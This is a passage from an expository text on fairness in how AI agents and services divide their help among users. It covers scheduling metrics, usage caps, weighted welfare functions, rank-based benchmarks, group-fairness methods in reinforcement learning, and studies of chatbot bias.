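Users who receive equal shares over a long period can still face long delays within it. In *Token Latency Fairness*, Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026) served a customer with modest demands alongside one with very heavy demands. The modest customer waited 3.2 seconds for the first token under their system, but about a minute and a half, 28 times as long, under the Virtual Token Counter.

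Their system, FairInference, guarantees a maximum delay for every token to each customer who stays within a fair share. A token that would have arrived after $d$ seconds on a machine that reserved that share for the customer must arrive within $d+\delta$ seconds on the shared machine. With $\delta=1$, a token that would have taken 2 seconds must arrive within 3. With $\delta=0$, the operator would in effect have to split the machine into fixed parts, some of which would often stand idle. A larger $\delta$ lets customers use one another's spare capacity but allows longer delays.

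### Slowdown

AI agents make the problem harder because one task may involve hundreds of calls to a model, with a possible delay at each. Lee and colleagues therefore apply the measure of slowdown described earlier to the whole task:

$$S=\frac{T_{\text{shared}}+T_{\text{queue}}}{T_{\text{alone}}},$$

where $T_{\text{shared}}$ is its running time on the shared machines, $T_{\text{queue}}$ is its waiting time and $T_{\text{alone}}$ is its running time without competition. The time that an agent spends using other tools, such as a web browser, doesn't count.

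Their correction for busy machines compares the task with an equal split. If $N$ tasks share $G$ machines, each task is entitled to a fraction $\rho=\min(1,G/N)$ of one machine. Its normalised slowdown is

$$U=\frac{1}{T_{\text{alone}}}\int\rho(t)\,dt,$$

where the integral covers all the time that the task spends running or waiting. Suppose three tasks share one machine throughout, and one of them would need ten minutes alone. If it takes thirty minutes, its slowdown is 3, but its normalised slowdown is 1 because it got exactly a third of the machine. If it takes an hour, its normalised slowdown is 2, and it has fallen behind its fair share.

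Their November 2026 system, Duru, uses this number while tasks are still running. It estimates $T_{\text{alone}}$ from earlier measurements of how fast each model runs on each type of machine. On recorded tasks, the estimates were wrong by less than 2 per cent on average. Duru puts the tasks with the highest normalised slowdown at the front of the queue. Sometimes a waiting task can't start because the others have filled the memory with intermediate results they will need again. If the waiting task's normalised slowdown reaches 1, Duru starts it anyway, and may pause other tasks to make room. It can also add machines when slowdowns approach a limit the operator has set.

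Lee and colleagues tested Duru in 15 combinations of models, recorded tasks and machines. They measured the 99th percentile of normalised slowdown, the level that only one task in a hundred exceeds. Duru lowered it by a geometric mean of 44.4 per cent while producing between 91.8 and 127.4 per cent of the baseline system's output. In 14 of the combinations, the reduction was between 13.8 and 79.5 per cent. In the other, the slowdown got worse because long inputs held up the tasks running beside them, which a better queue could not prevent.

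The 99th percentile matters because a change can help the typical user and hurt the unlucky one. In one test, keeping tasks' intermediate results in memory lowered the median normalised slowdown from 1.4 to 1.0 but raised the 99th percentile from 6.6 to 10.7. Fairness did not require extra processors in a simulation of 48 hours of traffic from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. With Duru, 97.4 per cent of tasks took no more than five times as long as they would have alone, on an average of 76 processors. With Nvidia's Dynamo, a widely used system, the figure was 93.4 per cent, on 89 processors.

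Measuring fairness by slowdown also involves assumptions about what people are owed. Like the Nash product, it compares ratios, so a one-minute task that takes two minutes counts the same as a one-hour task that takes two hours. Lee and colleagues also divide capacity among tasks, not people. If an agent starts several helpers to work on one task, they split a single share, so a user gains nothing by adding helpers. But someone who starts ten separate tasks gets ten shares. An office that wanted to treat its staff equally would have to divide capacity by person instead.

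### Caps and tiers

Companies that sell AI to the public mostly divide service with usage caps. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would add weekly limits to the five-hour limits already on its paid plans, and estimated that the weekly limits would affect fewer than 5 per cent of subscribers. OpenAI removed its five-hour limits on ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex in the summer of 2026, then restored them in August for subscribers to its Plus plan, but not for those on the more expensive Pro plans. Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of Codex and ChatGPT, said the limits would help the company manage its computing resources and keep weekly allowances generous (Gangwar, 2026, *Bad news*).

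In October, OpenAI planned to reduce the allowance on its $200 plan. After a backlash, it doubled the limits for Business Premium and for all its Pro plans ($100, $200 and $500), according to *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* (McNeal, 2026).

Businesses that build on these models can choose among more kinds of service. Lee and colleagues list six, including machines that serve a single customer, reserved capacity, priority in the queue, and cheap batch processing for people who can wait. Someone with a large job that isn't urgent can pay less and leave the fast machines to others, as the analyst in the auction left the daytime hours to the support worker.

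Many users object less to having a limit than to not knowing what it will be. The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026), a blog post that collects complaints from online forums, quotes people who found that weekly allowances "reset constantly" or that a cap ran out within minutes. A few selected complaints don't show how common the problem is, but they bear on the practical argument for dividing service, which is attractive mainly because everyone can see what they are getting. A user who can't predict her allowance, or tell what is using it up, loses much of that advantage.

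OpenAI has also begun testing a single allowance for both Chat and Work. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner* notes that heavy users could run out sooner, and that the company reportedly planned to extend the change to Plus, Pro and Business plans in December 2026. A similar merger of the limits for ChatGPT and Codex annoyed subscribers, according to TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'*. Dworkin might have liked the principle, since people can use a single allowance for whatever matters most to them. But merging two allowances leaves people worse off if the new one is smaller than the old ones combined.

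A cap stops any one subscriber from using too much, but unlike a fair share, it doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum. Like a limit on requests per minute, it can also turn people away when machines are idle.

### Stronger claims

Few organisations think that every user has the same claim. A scheduler that counts tokens can allow for this by dividing each charge by the user's weight. If user 1 in the earlier example has a weight of 2, a request that would have added 2,000 to her counter adds only 1,000. The scheduler then serves two of her long requests, instead of one, for every ten short ones from user 2. Deciding which users should have a higher weight is harder than applying the weights.

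Payment is the most common reason to give some users priority. Customers who pay for priority help fund the machines, and a provider that ignored payment would soon have fewer machines to share. But Dworkin's auction is fair only because everyone starts with the same number of clamshells to bid. When a company sells priority to people with very different incomes, what each person pays partly reflects how rich they are. In an office where the employer pays, payment can't be used to decide which employee should go first.

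Need is a better reason when the stakes are high. A nurse asking about a dose should not have to wait while the agent formats somebody's slides. But need is harder to check than payment, and people may exaggerate it. Considering contribution can sometimes solve that problem. In the karma systems described earlier, someone who claims to be in a hurry today must already have earned credits by being patient. This works for colleagues whose urgent days come at different times, but it works badly for someone who needs help every day.

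*Fair Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Gini Welfare Functions* (Yu, Siddique and Weng, 2023) shows how to combine unequal claims with priority for the worst-off. Ordinary generalized Gini welfare, a weighted sum that favours the lowest returns, treats all users alike. The paper gives each user an importance weight, so that an important user counts as several people.

In their example, three users have returns of 10, 5 and 15, and the Gini weights are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1. User 1's importance is 4/6 and the others' is 1/6 each, so user 1 counts as four people. The sorted list of six returns is 5, 10, 10, 10, 10 and 15. Each Gini weight covers two places in the list, giving weights of 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. The weighted total is 110, and dividing it by the sum of the weights, 12, gives a score of 9.17. If users 2 and 3 swap returns, the score stays the same because their claims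 are equal. If they have 12 and 8 instead of 5 and 15, the score rises to 9.67.

Importance weights need not produce whole numbers of people, so the general formula uses a function $w^*$ that rises from 0 to 1. It joins the running totals of the Gini weights with straight lines. If $p_{(k)}$ is the importance of the user with the $k$th lowest return, the weight on the $i$th lowest return is

$$\omega_i=w^*\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{i}p_{(k)}\Big)-w^*\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{i-1}p_{(k)}\Big).$$

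The same formula can help the strong or the weak, depending on whose claim counts for more. Among the three policies in the running example, Gini weights of 3, 2 and 1 put A (12, 8, 1) narrowly ahead of B (9, 6, 3) when all claims are equal. Counting one user twice makes a list of four places, with weights in the ratio 9:7:5:3. If user 1 counts twice because she has a more expensive plan, A scores 161, B 141 and C 111. If user 3 counts twice because her need is greater, B scores 105, C 104 and A 92.

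A large importance weight can defeat the purpose of Gini welfare. In the example from Yu and colleagues, a unit of benefit for user 1 counts twice as much as a unit for either other user, even when user 1 is already the best-off. The transfer principle then holds only between users with equal claims.

Yu and colleagues tested their method on the same kinds of simulation as Siddique and colleagues had used in 2020. In the simulated conservation programme, abalone would otherwise far outnumber sea otters. Giving otters an importance weight of 0.9 and abalone 0.1 nearly balanced the two populations with one of the training algorithms, so weights can make up for an unequal start. At a simulated road junction, directions with higher weights had shorter waits, but the waits for north and south stayed close together even when their weights differed, because a green light often serves both. A team's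 AI assistant has the same difficulty when one employee has a stronger claim but everyone reads the report the assistant writes. The method also needs a figure for each user's benefit, whereas the main practical advantage of dividing service is that it doesn't need one.

### Requests from people of different rank

In a workplace, the most common reason for treating one request as stronger than another is probably the requester's rank. Yang and colleagues define a shared assistant's aim in a way that allows a chief executive to override an engineer, and they tested how well 26 language models could follow such an order of precedence. Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, simulates employees with authority levels from 1 to 10. Several employees give the model instructions at once, and each instruction includes its sender's name.

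The model first has to decide which instructions to accept. It should put the company's overall interests before personal side requests and, where instructions conflict, follow the person with more authority. The researchers score this choice with

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{valid instructions accepted}}{\text{instructions accepted}+\text{valid instructions}}.$$

If four instructions are valid and a model accepts three of them plus one invalid one, it scores 6/8, or 75 per cent. The model then carries out the instructions, which include requirements that a program can check, such as keeping a report under 100 words.

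Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when users' requests conflicted. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of them.

| Model | Requests agree | Requests conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2 | 91.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 94.2 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4 | 82.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86 | 62 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64 | 50 |

The best models lose only a few points, so the difficulty may fade as models improve, though a model that carries out instructions well may still choose badly among them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.4 per cent for execution but only 39.1 per cent for its choices. Yang and colleagues point out that developers train models mostly on conversations with one user, which gives the models no rule for settling conflicts. They warn that a model may favour whoever writes most assertively or appears most often. If so, an assistant without a clear rule would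 divide its help unequally, and the people who got less would find it hard to say why.

Models also had trouble when everyone's claim was equal. In another part of the benchmark, the model had to find a meeting time that suited every required participant, asking for their availability where necessary. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80.1 per cent of cases.

A high score on the conflict test shows only that a model obeys the ranking it was given, not that the ranking is fair. A model that found a reasonable compromise between a manager and an intern could lose marks. Yang and colleagues say that their fixed hierarchy is "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation". They think an assistant should take authority from an explicit, auditable policy, based on things like who owns a project or who has delegated a decision, and that users should be able to contest its decisions. An assistant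 that looked only at seniority could worsen existing inequalities of power.

One way to make the policy explicit is to take the decision away from the language model. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, built a program that looks up each user's rank and permissions before the model sees any request. It decides which requests take precedence, has the model answer each user separately, and checks the answers before sending them. On four models, this raised instruction-following accuracy on Muses-Bench by up to 48.9 percentage points. The program enforces whatever ranks an organisation enters, so an intern whose requests always lose to a manager's would have to complain to the people who set the ranks.

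## The case for equal results between groups

An assistant can give everyone in an office the same number of tokens and still write worse answers for people whose English is imperfect. A scheduler that counts tokens wouldn't detect this, and the people affected might not notice either, because each sees only their own answers. On one view, the unfairness that most needs preventing is an agent serving one social group worse than another.

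The main reason to seek equal results between groups is that group differences accumulate. Someone who gets a bad answer by chance will probably get a better one next time. But if an assistant regularly gives bad answers to immigrants, it harms people who may already have had trouble with employers, banks and landlords. Past disadvantage can also distort the data an agent learns from. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, give the example of a minority to whom banks have seldom lent. The banks have little evidence of how reliably members of this minority repay, so a system trained on the banks' records may wrongly treat them as bad risks and refuse them again.

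### Limiting the return gap

Let $J_A(\pi)$ and $J_B(\pi)$ be the average returns of two groups of users when the agent follows policy $\pi$. The difference between them is the *return gap*. The agent maximises whatever its operator wants, $J(\pi)$, but may use only policies that keep the gap within a limit $\epsilon$:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |J_A(\pi)-J_B(\pi)|\le\epsilon.$$

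In the running example, the gap is 9 under policy A, 4.5 under B and 1 under C. A limit of 5 rules out A, and B has the larger sum of the remaining two. An agent that can choose at random does slightly better by following A with probability 1/9 and B otherwise. The gap in expected returns is then exactly 5, and the expected sum rises from 18 to 18.33. Wen and colleagues prove that the best policy under such a limit sometimes has to randomise.

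The designer must also decide whose reward to compare between groups. Wen and colleagues have the agent maximise the bank's profit while limiting the gap between groups in applicants' benefit. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, criticise methods that compare how much the decision-maker gains from each group, because the decision-maker's interests may differ from those of the groups. For example, an assistant could keep men and women chatting for equally long but be much more useful to the men.

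Sometimes no policy can keep the gap between groups within the limit. In *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, Chi, Shen and colleagues (2021) imagine that one group starts in a good state, the other starts in a bad one, and the agent's actions can't move anyone to a different state. The gap is then the same under every policy.

### Training under a limit

If the agent knows how its actions affect people, it can find the best policy exactly. Wen and colleagues do this by choosing how the agent spends its time instead of choosing the policy directly. Let $x_{s,a}$ be the share of time, discounted as usual, that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Each state includes the group of the person concerned. To make the groups' average benefits equal, the method solves

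$$\max_x\sum_{s,a}x_{s,a}R_{s,a}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1{p_A}\sum_{s\in A,\,a}x_{s,a}\,\rho_{s,a}=\frac1{p_B}\sum_{s\in B,\,a}x_{s,a}\,\rho_{s,a},$$

where $R$ is the operator's reward, $\rho$ is the person's benefit, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the groups' shares of the population. Further equations ensure that the agent enters each state as often as its earlier actions lead there. Every expression is a sum with fixed coefficients, so standard software for linear programming can solve the problem quickly. The policy follows from the answer: in state $s$, the agent takes action $a$ with probability $x_{s,a}/\sum_{a'}x_{s,a'}$.

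For problems with too many states, Wen and colleagues use trial and error. The program generates many random policies, runs each one and estimates its return gap. If enough of them meet the limit, it generates new policies similar to the ones with the highest reward among them. If too few do, it generates new policies similar to the ones with the smallest gaps.

They tested this second method on simulated loan applicants, using credit-score data for white applicants and for a combined group of black, Hispanic and Asian applicants. In the simulation, being refused a loan makes it harder to repay a later one. The gap in the table is the difference in how often the two groups are offered loans.

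| Policy | Bank's reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores race, no limit on the gap | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Limits the gap, but assumes that decisions don't change applicants | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Limits the gap to 0.10 and allows for such changes | 10.40 | 0.10 |
| Gives everyone the same chance of a loan | 10.00 | 0 |

Ignoring race produced by far the largest gap, and reducing that gap to 0.10 lowered the bank's reward by only 0.3 per cent. The loss could be quite different in real lending, since the researchers chose several of the simulation's settings by hand. They also counted every loan as a benefit, although a loan may leave borrowers worse off if they can't repay it.

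Chi and colleagues designed their method for recommenders, where the number of possible states is enormous. If both groups get the same rewards in the same states and the agent follows one policy for everyone, then

$$|J_A-J_B|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d(\mu_A,\mu_B),$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ describe how much time each group spends in each state, and $d$ measures how different they are. The gap must therefore be small if the two groups pass through similar states. Each group has its own neural network, which turns a user's history into a summary for the recommender. During training, the program repeatedly adjusts these networks to make the two groups' summaries look alike.

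The researchers simulated users from real ratings of films and books, and made 32 recommendations to each. They compared men with women for films, and younger with older people for both books and films. More frequent alignment of the groups narrowed the gap in satisfaction in every comparison, but also lowered overall satisfaction. This trade-off is likely wherever the best recommendations would take the groups through very different states.

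*Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Satija, Lazaric and colleagues, 2023) applies the limit while the agent is still learning and can only estimate the groups' returns. The agent compares the highest plausible return for one group with the lowest plausible return for the other. Suppose the limit is 2 and a policy's estimated returns are 10 and 9. If each estimate could be wrong by 1.5, the true gap could be as large as 4, so the agent may not use the policy yet. Once the possible error falls to 0.4, the gap can't exceed 1.8 and the agent may use the policy. Until then, it uses a policy that the operator already knows to be fair, such as lending to everyone. With high probability, the agent never exceeds the limit. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the method to agents that must stay within the limit on each of several tasks.

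The guarantee depends on starting with a fair policy, which Satija and colleagues admit is a strong assumption. In one of their tests, large and small simulated robots had to find their way through a maze, and the starting policy favoured the small ones by a wide margin. Training narrowed the gap, partly by delaying the small robots' progress until the large ones could reach the goal too.

A looser approach penalizes the gap during training instead of forbidding it. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) does this with PPO, the training algorithm mentioned earlier. One version compares groups only among people who are alike in some other relevant way, which would suit a tutor whose pupils start at different levels.

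### Choosing by merit

An older rule says nothing about groups. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2017), in another paper titled *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, require that an agent never choose a worse action more often than a better one. If $Q^*(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent can expect in the long run after taking action $a$ in state $s$, the rule is

$$Q^*(s,a)\ge Q^*(s,a')\;\Rightarrow\;\Pr(a\mid s)\ge\Pr(a'\mid s).$$

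In Jabbari and colleagues' main example, a firm decides which applicants to hire. It may favour one population only if hiring from that population is better for the firm in the long run. The rule applies even while the agent is still learning, because the researchers think an agent exempt from it could badly mistreat the people it learns from.

For ARMMAN's calls, this rule would let the agent always choose the woman with an index of 1.29 over the woman with 0.96. If most women with lower indices belonged to one caste, the agent could neglect that caste entirely. A limit on the return gap might forbid this. The merit rule also permits what Jabbari and colleagues call "conditional discrimination". A firm could hire from group A whenever group A's applicants were better, but toss a coin whenever group B's applicants were better, because the rule never requires it to favour the better applicant.

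Even this modest rule can make learning extremely slow. Jabbari and colleagues describe a row of states, possibly with a larger reward at the far end, in which moving right takes the agent one step forward and moving left sends it back to the start. Until the agent reaches the end, it can't tell whether moving right is better, so it has to toss a coin at every step. Reaching the end of a row that needs 20 moves to the right takes about two million tosses on average, while an agent free to explore could get there in 20 steps. Allowing slightly unequal probabilities hardly helps. The researchers therefore relax the rule to let the agent favour an action that is only slightly worse than another. The learning time then no longer grows exponentially with the number of states, though it still does with how far ahead the agent has to plan.

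The merit rule prevents an agent from favouring people without a good reason. Someone who worries about group disadvantage will think this is too little, because a person's bad schooling or poor health care can give the agent a good reason to help somebody else instead.

### The same request under different names

OpenAI made the first large measurement of gaps between groups in real chats in 2024. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and had the model answer them again with different user names in its memory. The names suggested a man or a woman who was Asian, black, Hispanic or white. In one example, when a user asked for five simple projects for "ece", ChatGPT suggested projects in electrical and computer engineering 95 per cent of the time if the user was called Anthony, but only about half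 the time if she was called Ashley. In its other answers to Ashley, it suggested projects in early childhood education.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o, compare pairs of replies. Without being told which name went with which reply, it judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. Some pairs will look stereotyped by chance, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which pairs went against the stereotype from the rate at which they fit it.

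OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports no significant difference between groups in the quality of replies, including in a random sample of 100,000 chats. It puts the rate of harmful stereotypes at around 0.1 per cent overall, and up to about 1 per cent in some areas for older models. Requests for stories had the highest rate.

GPT-4o agreed with human raters about the direction of a stereotype in 90 per cent of cases for gender, but in only 42 per cent for comparisons between white and Hispanic users, so the low rates for race are less reliable. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that people in different groups also write differently and ask about different things, which their method of changing the name can't detect. The result is good evidence that a name alone made little difference to the quality of ChatGPT's replies in 2024, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT served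 different groups equally well.

### Facts in the assistant's memory

Assistants increasingly remember more about their users than their names. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on emotional understanding. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly gets a promotion, and the model must say what he is most likely to feel (joy). The questions are about other people, so the right answer shouldn't depend on who is asking. The researchers also removed nine of the 42 questions because reviewers thought the answers might reasonably vary between social groups.

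They then put a user profile into each model's instructions. They had written 30 profiles in two versions, one in which the user had money, connections and a supportive family, and one in which the user faced obstacles in each of these areas. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
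| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |

Six of the 15 models did significantly better for advantaged users, by between 1.3 and 5.2 percentage points. Qwen2.5 7B did better for disadvantaged users, and the other eight showed no significant difference. For some models, having a user profile mattered much more than what it contained. Llama 3.2 lost about 20 points even when the profile described a rich, well-connected user, so the problem may largely be that irrelevant facts distract the model.

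In another test, the models advised users about their feelings. Judging by experts' rankings of the possible answers, Claude 3.7 gave worse advice to women and non-binary people than to men, while one version of Qwen3 4B gave worse advice to men. It's hard to say how much worse a real user's experience would be, because the profiles were invented, the questions were multiple-choice, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

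The bias may be fairly easy to reduce. Fang and colleagues trained two small models on 500 examples in which the better answer recognised that the user's profile was irrelevant. In one model, an advantage of 5.5 points for privileged users became a disadvantage of 2.3, and its accuracy when given profiles rose by about ten points. In the other, the advantage fell from 1.7 points to 0.4. Both models became slightly worse at following instructions.

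### Imperfect English

OpenAI's test sent the same words under every name, so it couldn't have detected a penalty for writing poor English. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) measured this penalty with a dataset called FABLE. The researchers started from real requests for help with writing and used a model to translate the Chinese ones into English at different levels of skill. FABLE's 190,911 variants differ in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation. A weak version of one request begins, "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". The researchers gave 5,000 of the variants to 34 open-weight models, and another model rated the replies from 1 to 5.

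When a request scored one point higher on one of four dimensions, each rated on a four-point scale, the reply tended to score 0.04 to 0.14 points higher for quality. The estimate leaves out organisation, which overlapped too much with the other dimensions to separate. A request one point lower on all four would get a reply 0.26 to 0.46 points worse, whereas using a model a tenth the size lowered quality by about 0.21 points. The 34 models didn't copy users' spelling mistakes much, but in a separate test, three models tended to match weak organisation and vocabulary. Someone who asks for a letter because she finds it hard to organise one may therefore get a badly organised letter.

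Part of the effect may be due to missing information. Content had one of the two largest effects, and the instructions for low content asked for vague, undeveloped ideas. The rating model judged each reply against a full translation of the original request, so it could mark a reply down for omitting something the weak version never mentioned. Human reviewers rated the translations 4.13 out of 5 on average for preserving meaning. Zhou and colleagues also compared pairs of requests with similar meanings. Better content, vocabulary and mechanics were still associated with better replies, but organisation made almost no difference and better grammar was associated with slightly worse replies.

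The study has other limits. A model wrote the weak English, all of it from Chinese, and the rating model's scores correlated with people's at only 0.55. The study also covers only first replies and leaves out the leading commercial models. A user can ask for improvements, though that takes time a fluent writer wouldn't need to spend. Even so, this is the best evidence of the three that assistants serve some groups worse, because real users differ in how they write and an assistant can't avoid seeing it.

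### Neglect that averages hide

Equal averages can hide a great deal. If two members of one group get returns of 10 and 0, and two members of another get 5 each, the return gap is zero although one person gets nothing. Groups also overlap, so an agent can be fair to men and women, and to old and young, while neglecting older women and younger men:

| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10 | 0 | 5 |
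| Younger | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | |

Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 of them. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, set a minimum return for every group and avoid going through the whole list. Their program alternates between two steps:

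1. It trains a policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, but gives extra weight to rewards that go to certain groups.
2. It searches for the group that falls furthest short of its minimum under that policy, and increases that group's weight.

The result is a random choice among the policies found along the way. In tests on simulated networks, it came close to meeting the minimum for all the groups. Eaton and colleagues add up each group's rewards instead of averaging them, so a small group can look badly served just because it is small. They note that a designer can set a different minimum for each group, which would solve this.

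Smaller groups don't fully solve hidden neglect, because even older women differ from one another, and a very small group provides too little data for a reliable average. A defender of group fairness can reply that a limit on the return gap was never meant to be the only rule. An agent can also guarantee each person a minimum, as Herlihy and colleagues do, or use Gini weights within each group.

### Equality by serving people worse

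The more serious objection is that an agent can close a gap by treating the better-served group worse. Moving from policy A to policy C narrows the gap from 9 to 1, but users 1 and 2 together lose ten units while user 3 gains only three. In Chi and colleagues' example, the agent can't help some people, so it could equalise results only by harming the others. This is Parfit's Levelling Down Objection again, and Satija and colleagues accept that it applies to their method.

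Eaton and colleagues avoid this problem by maximising the return of the worst-off group instead of equalising returns. If some policy gives every group 5, the policy that is best for the worst-off group must give that group at least 5, so every group gets at least 5. Blandin and Kash respond to the same problem with a method that rewards the agent for improving the groups' qualifications as well as for narrowing the difference between them. With suitable settings, the method guarantees their "no-harm" principle.

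Maximising the worst-off group's return is a better aim than equality when one group's service can be improved without harming another's. If a company's model writes worse letters for people with weak English, the company should improve those letters, since making everyone else's worse would help nobody. The case for limiting the gap is stronger when an agent hands out something scarce, such as health workers' calls, because one group's advantage may then come directly at another's expense. But giving priority to the worst-off group instead of seeking equality also brings back the main problem with maximin, since a group that is very hard to help could use up most of the agent's resources.

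### Knowing who belongs to which group

Measuring a return gap requires knowing which users belong to which group. People may not want an assistant to record their religion or ethnicity, and Fang and colleagues' results suggest they have reason to worry about how it would use the information. But without such records, an operator may never find out that it serves some people badly.

An operator can check for gaps between groups without giving the agent these facts or asking users about themselves. OpenAI used invented names and published only overall figures, and Eloundou and colleagues suggest adding small random changes to the figures if a company reports them regularly. Fang and colleagues used invented profiles, and Zhou and colleagues used artificially weakened requests.

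Enforcing a limit while the agent is running is harder. Satija and colleagues' method requires knowing each user's group, and an office assistant will rarely have that information or a good reason to ask for it. Its developers can still correct the causes of unequal results that tests reveal, for example by training it to write a well-organised letter even when the request is badly organised. This would help everyone who writes such requests, whatever their group.

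## Over what period fairness should be judged

A limit on the gap between two groups can hold over a year even if the agent breaks it every week, as long as the groups take turns being ahead. Every other rule for dividing an agent's help also requires choosing a period over which to judge it. Suppose an assistant has two users and two weeks of work. If the users take turns, user 1 gets a benefit of 10 in the first week and nothing in the second, and user 2 gets the reverse. If the assistant splits each week evenly, each user gets only 4 a week because switching between jobs wastes time.

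| Measure | One week, turns | One week, even split | Both weeks, turns | Both weeks, even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 8 | 20 | 16 |
| Lowest return | 0 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Product | 0 | 16 | 100 | 64 |
| Gap between users | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under maximin or the Nash product, the even split is better if we judge each week separately, but taking turns is better if we judge the fortnight as a whole. A limit on the gap between users rules out turns if it applies weekly but allows them if it applies fortnightly. People who want equal shares of service also have to choose a period, because a user who gets no hours this week may still get half of them over the fortnight. The sum of benefits favours turns over either period, but a utilitarian still has to decide how far ahead the agent should look, because an agent that counts only this week's benefits will never start a job whose benefits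 come next month.

### Two ways to deliver 80,000 vaccines

Alamdari and colleagues imagine sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. An economical plan sends country A 20,000 doses a month for two months, then does the same for country B. A parallel plan sends each country 10,000 doses every month. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses under either plan, but the parallel plan seems fairer. Alamdari and colleagues define four notions of fairness over time, which differ in when we compare the countries.

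| Notion | When we compare | A's lead under the economical plan |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | Only at the end | 0 |
| Periodic | At regular intervals, here every two months | 40,000, then 0 |
| Anytime | After every step, here every month | 20,000, 40,000, 20,000, then 0 |
| Bounded | When some condition holds, here that 60,000 doses have arrived | 20,000 |

If we make more than one comparison, we also need a way to combine them. We could score each one separately and take the average or worst score. Or we could add up how far each country was above or below the average, so that its time behind can cancel its time ahead. Suppose the monthly shipments of 20,000 doses went to A, B, B and A. Country A would be 10,000 doses above the average after the first month, level after the second, 10,000 below after the third and level at the end. These deviations add up to zero, so by this measure the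 plan treats both countries alike. But the gap between the countries averages 10,000 doses, so a rule that scores each month separately would count the plan as somewhat unfair.

The economical plan seems wrong partly because doses are a poor measure of benefit. A dose that arrives in January protects someone for longer than one that arrives in April. If shipments arrive at the start of each month and we count months of protection up to the end of the fourth month, the economical plan gives A 140,000 and B 60,000, while the parallel plan gives each 100,000. So someone who compares the countries only at the end can still object to the economical plan if she counts months of protection rather than doses.

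A better argument for checking more often is that a programme may not last as long as its planners expect. If the money runs out after two months, B gets nothing under the economical plan. Likewise, a user whose turn comes last may get nothing if the company withdraws the assistant or she changes jobs first.

Requiring fairness after every step can be too strict, though. *Temporal Fair Division* (Chen, 2026) considers a planner who must hand out indivisible items one at a time and knows in advance what will arrive and how much everyone values it. A common standard of fairness is that nobody would prefer another person's items to her own if we removed one item from the other person's pile. The planner can always meet this standard after every item when there are two recipients, but not always when there are three or more. Chen gives a method that always meets a weaker standard. After every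 item, each of $n$ recipients would have at least $1/n$ of the total value so far, by her own valuation, if we added the best item she missed.

*Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) points out that fairness over one period doesn't guarantee fairness over another. An agent that is fair over a year may neglect someone for months. Conversely, if an agent is allowed to give one colleague an hour more than another each week, and the same person always gets the extra hour, the gap reaches 52 hours in a year.

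### A record of who got what

The present state may not show whose turn it is, as in the earlier example of the household's dessert. In another example from Alamdari and colleagues, someone hands out 24 doughnuts, one at a time, to three children who eat each one immediately. The scene therefore looks the same before the last doughnut as before the first.

The remedy is to add a *fairness memory* to the state. If $s$ is the ordinary state and $m$ is the memory, the agent chooses its action from the pair $(s,m)$ and then updates the memory by a fixed rule,

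$$m_{t+1}=\mu(m_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

where $a_t$ is the action it took. For the doughnuts, the memory is a list of how many each child has had. If it reads (8, 7, 8), the last doughnut should go to the second child. The next pair depends only on the present pair and the action, so the agent again faces an ordinary Markov decision process. If the programmer scores the list at each step and uses the score as the reward, standard reinforcement learning can find a fair policy. For periodic fairness, the memory also needs a counter that shows when the next check is due.

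The welfare function determines what the memory should contain. If only differences between users matter, the agent can subtract the lowest total from every user's total and store (1, 0, 1) instead of (8, 7, 8). These differences aren't enough for the Nash product, which depends on proportional changes.

A memory also gives the agent more situations to learn about. Alamdari and colleagues address this by using each experience several times. Suppose the agent hands a customer a doughnut when the memory is (3, 2, 4). The program can calculate what the new memory and the reward would have been if the memory had been (4, 2, 5), and the agent learns from that imaginary case too. In a simulated shop with five customers, this method led to higher Nash scores than the other learning methods they tried.

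### Five friends and a restaurant

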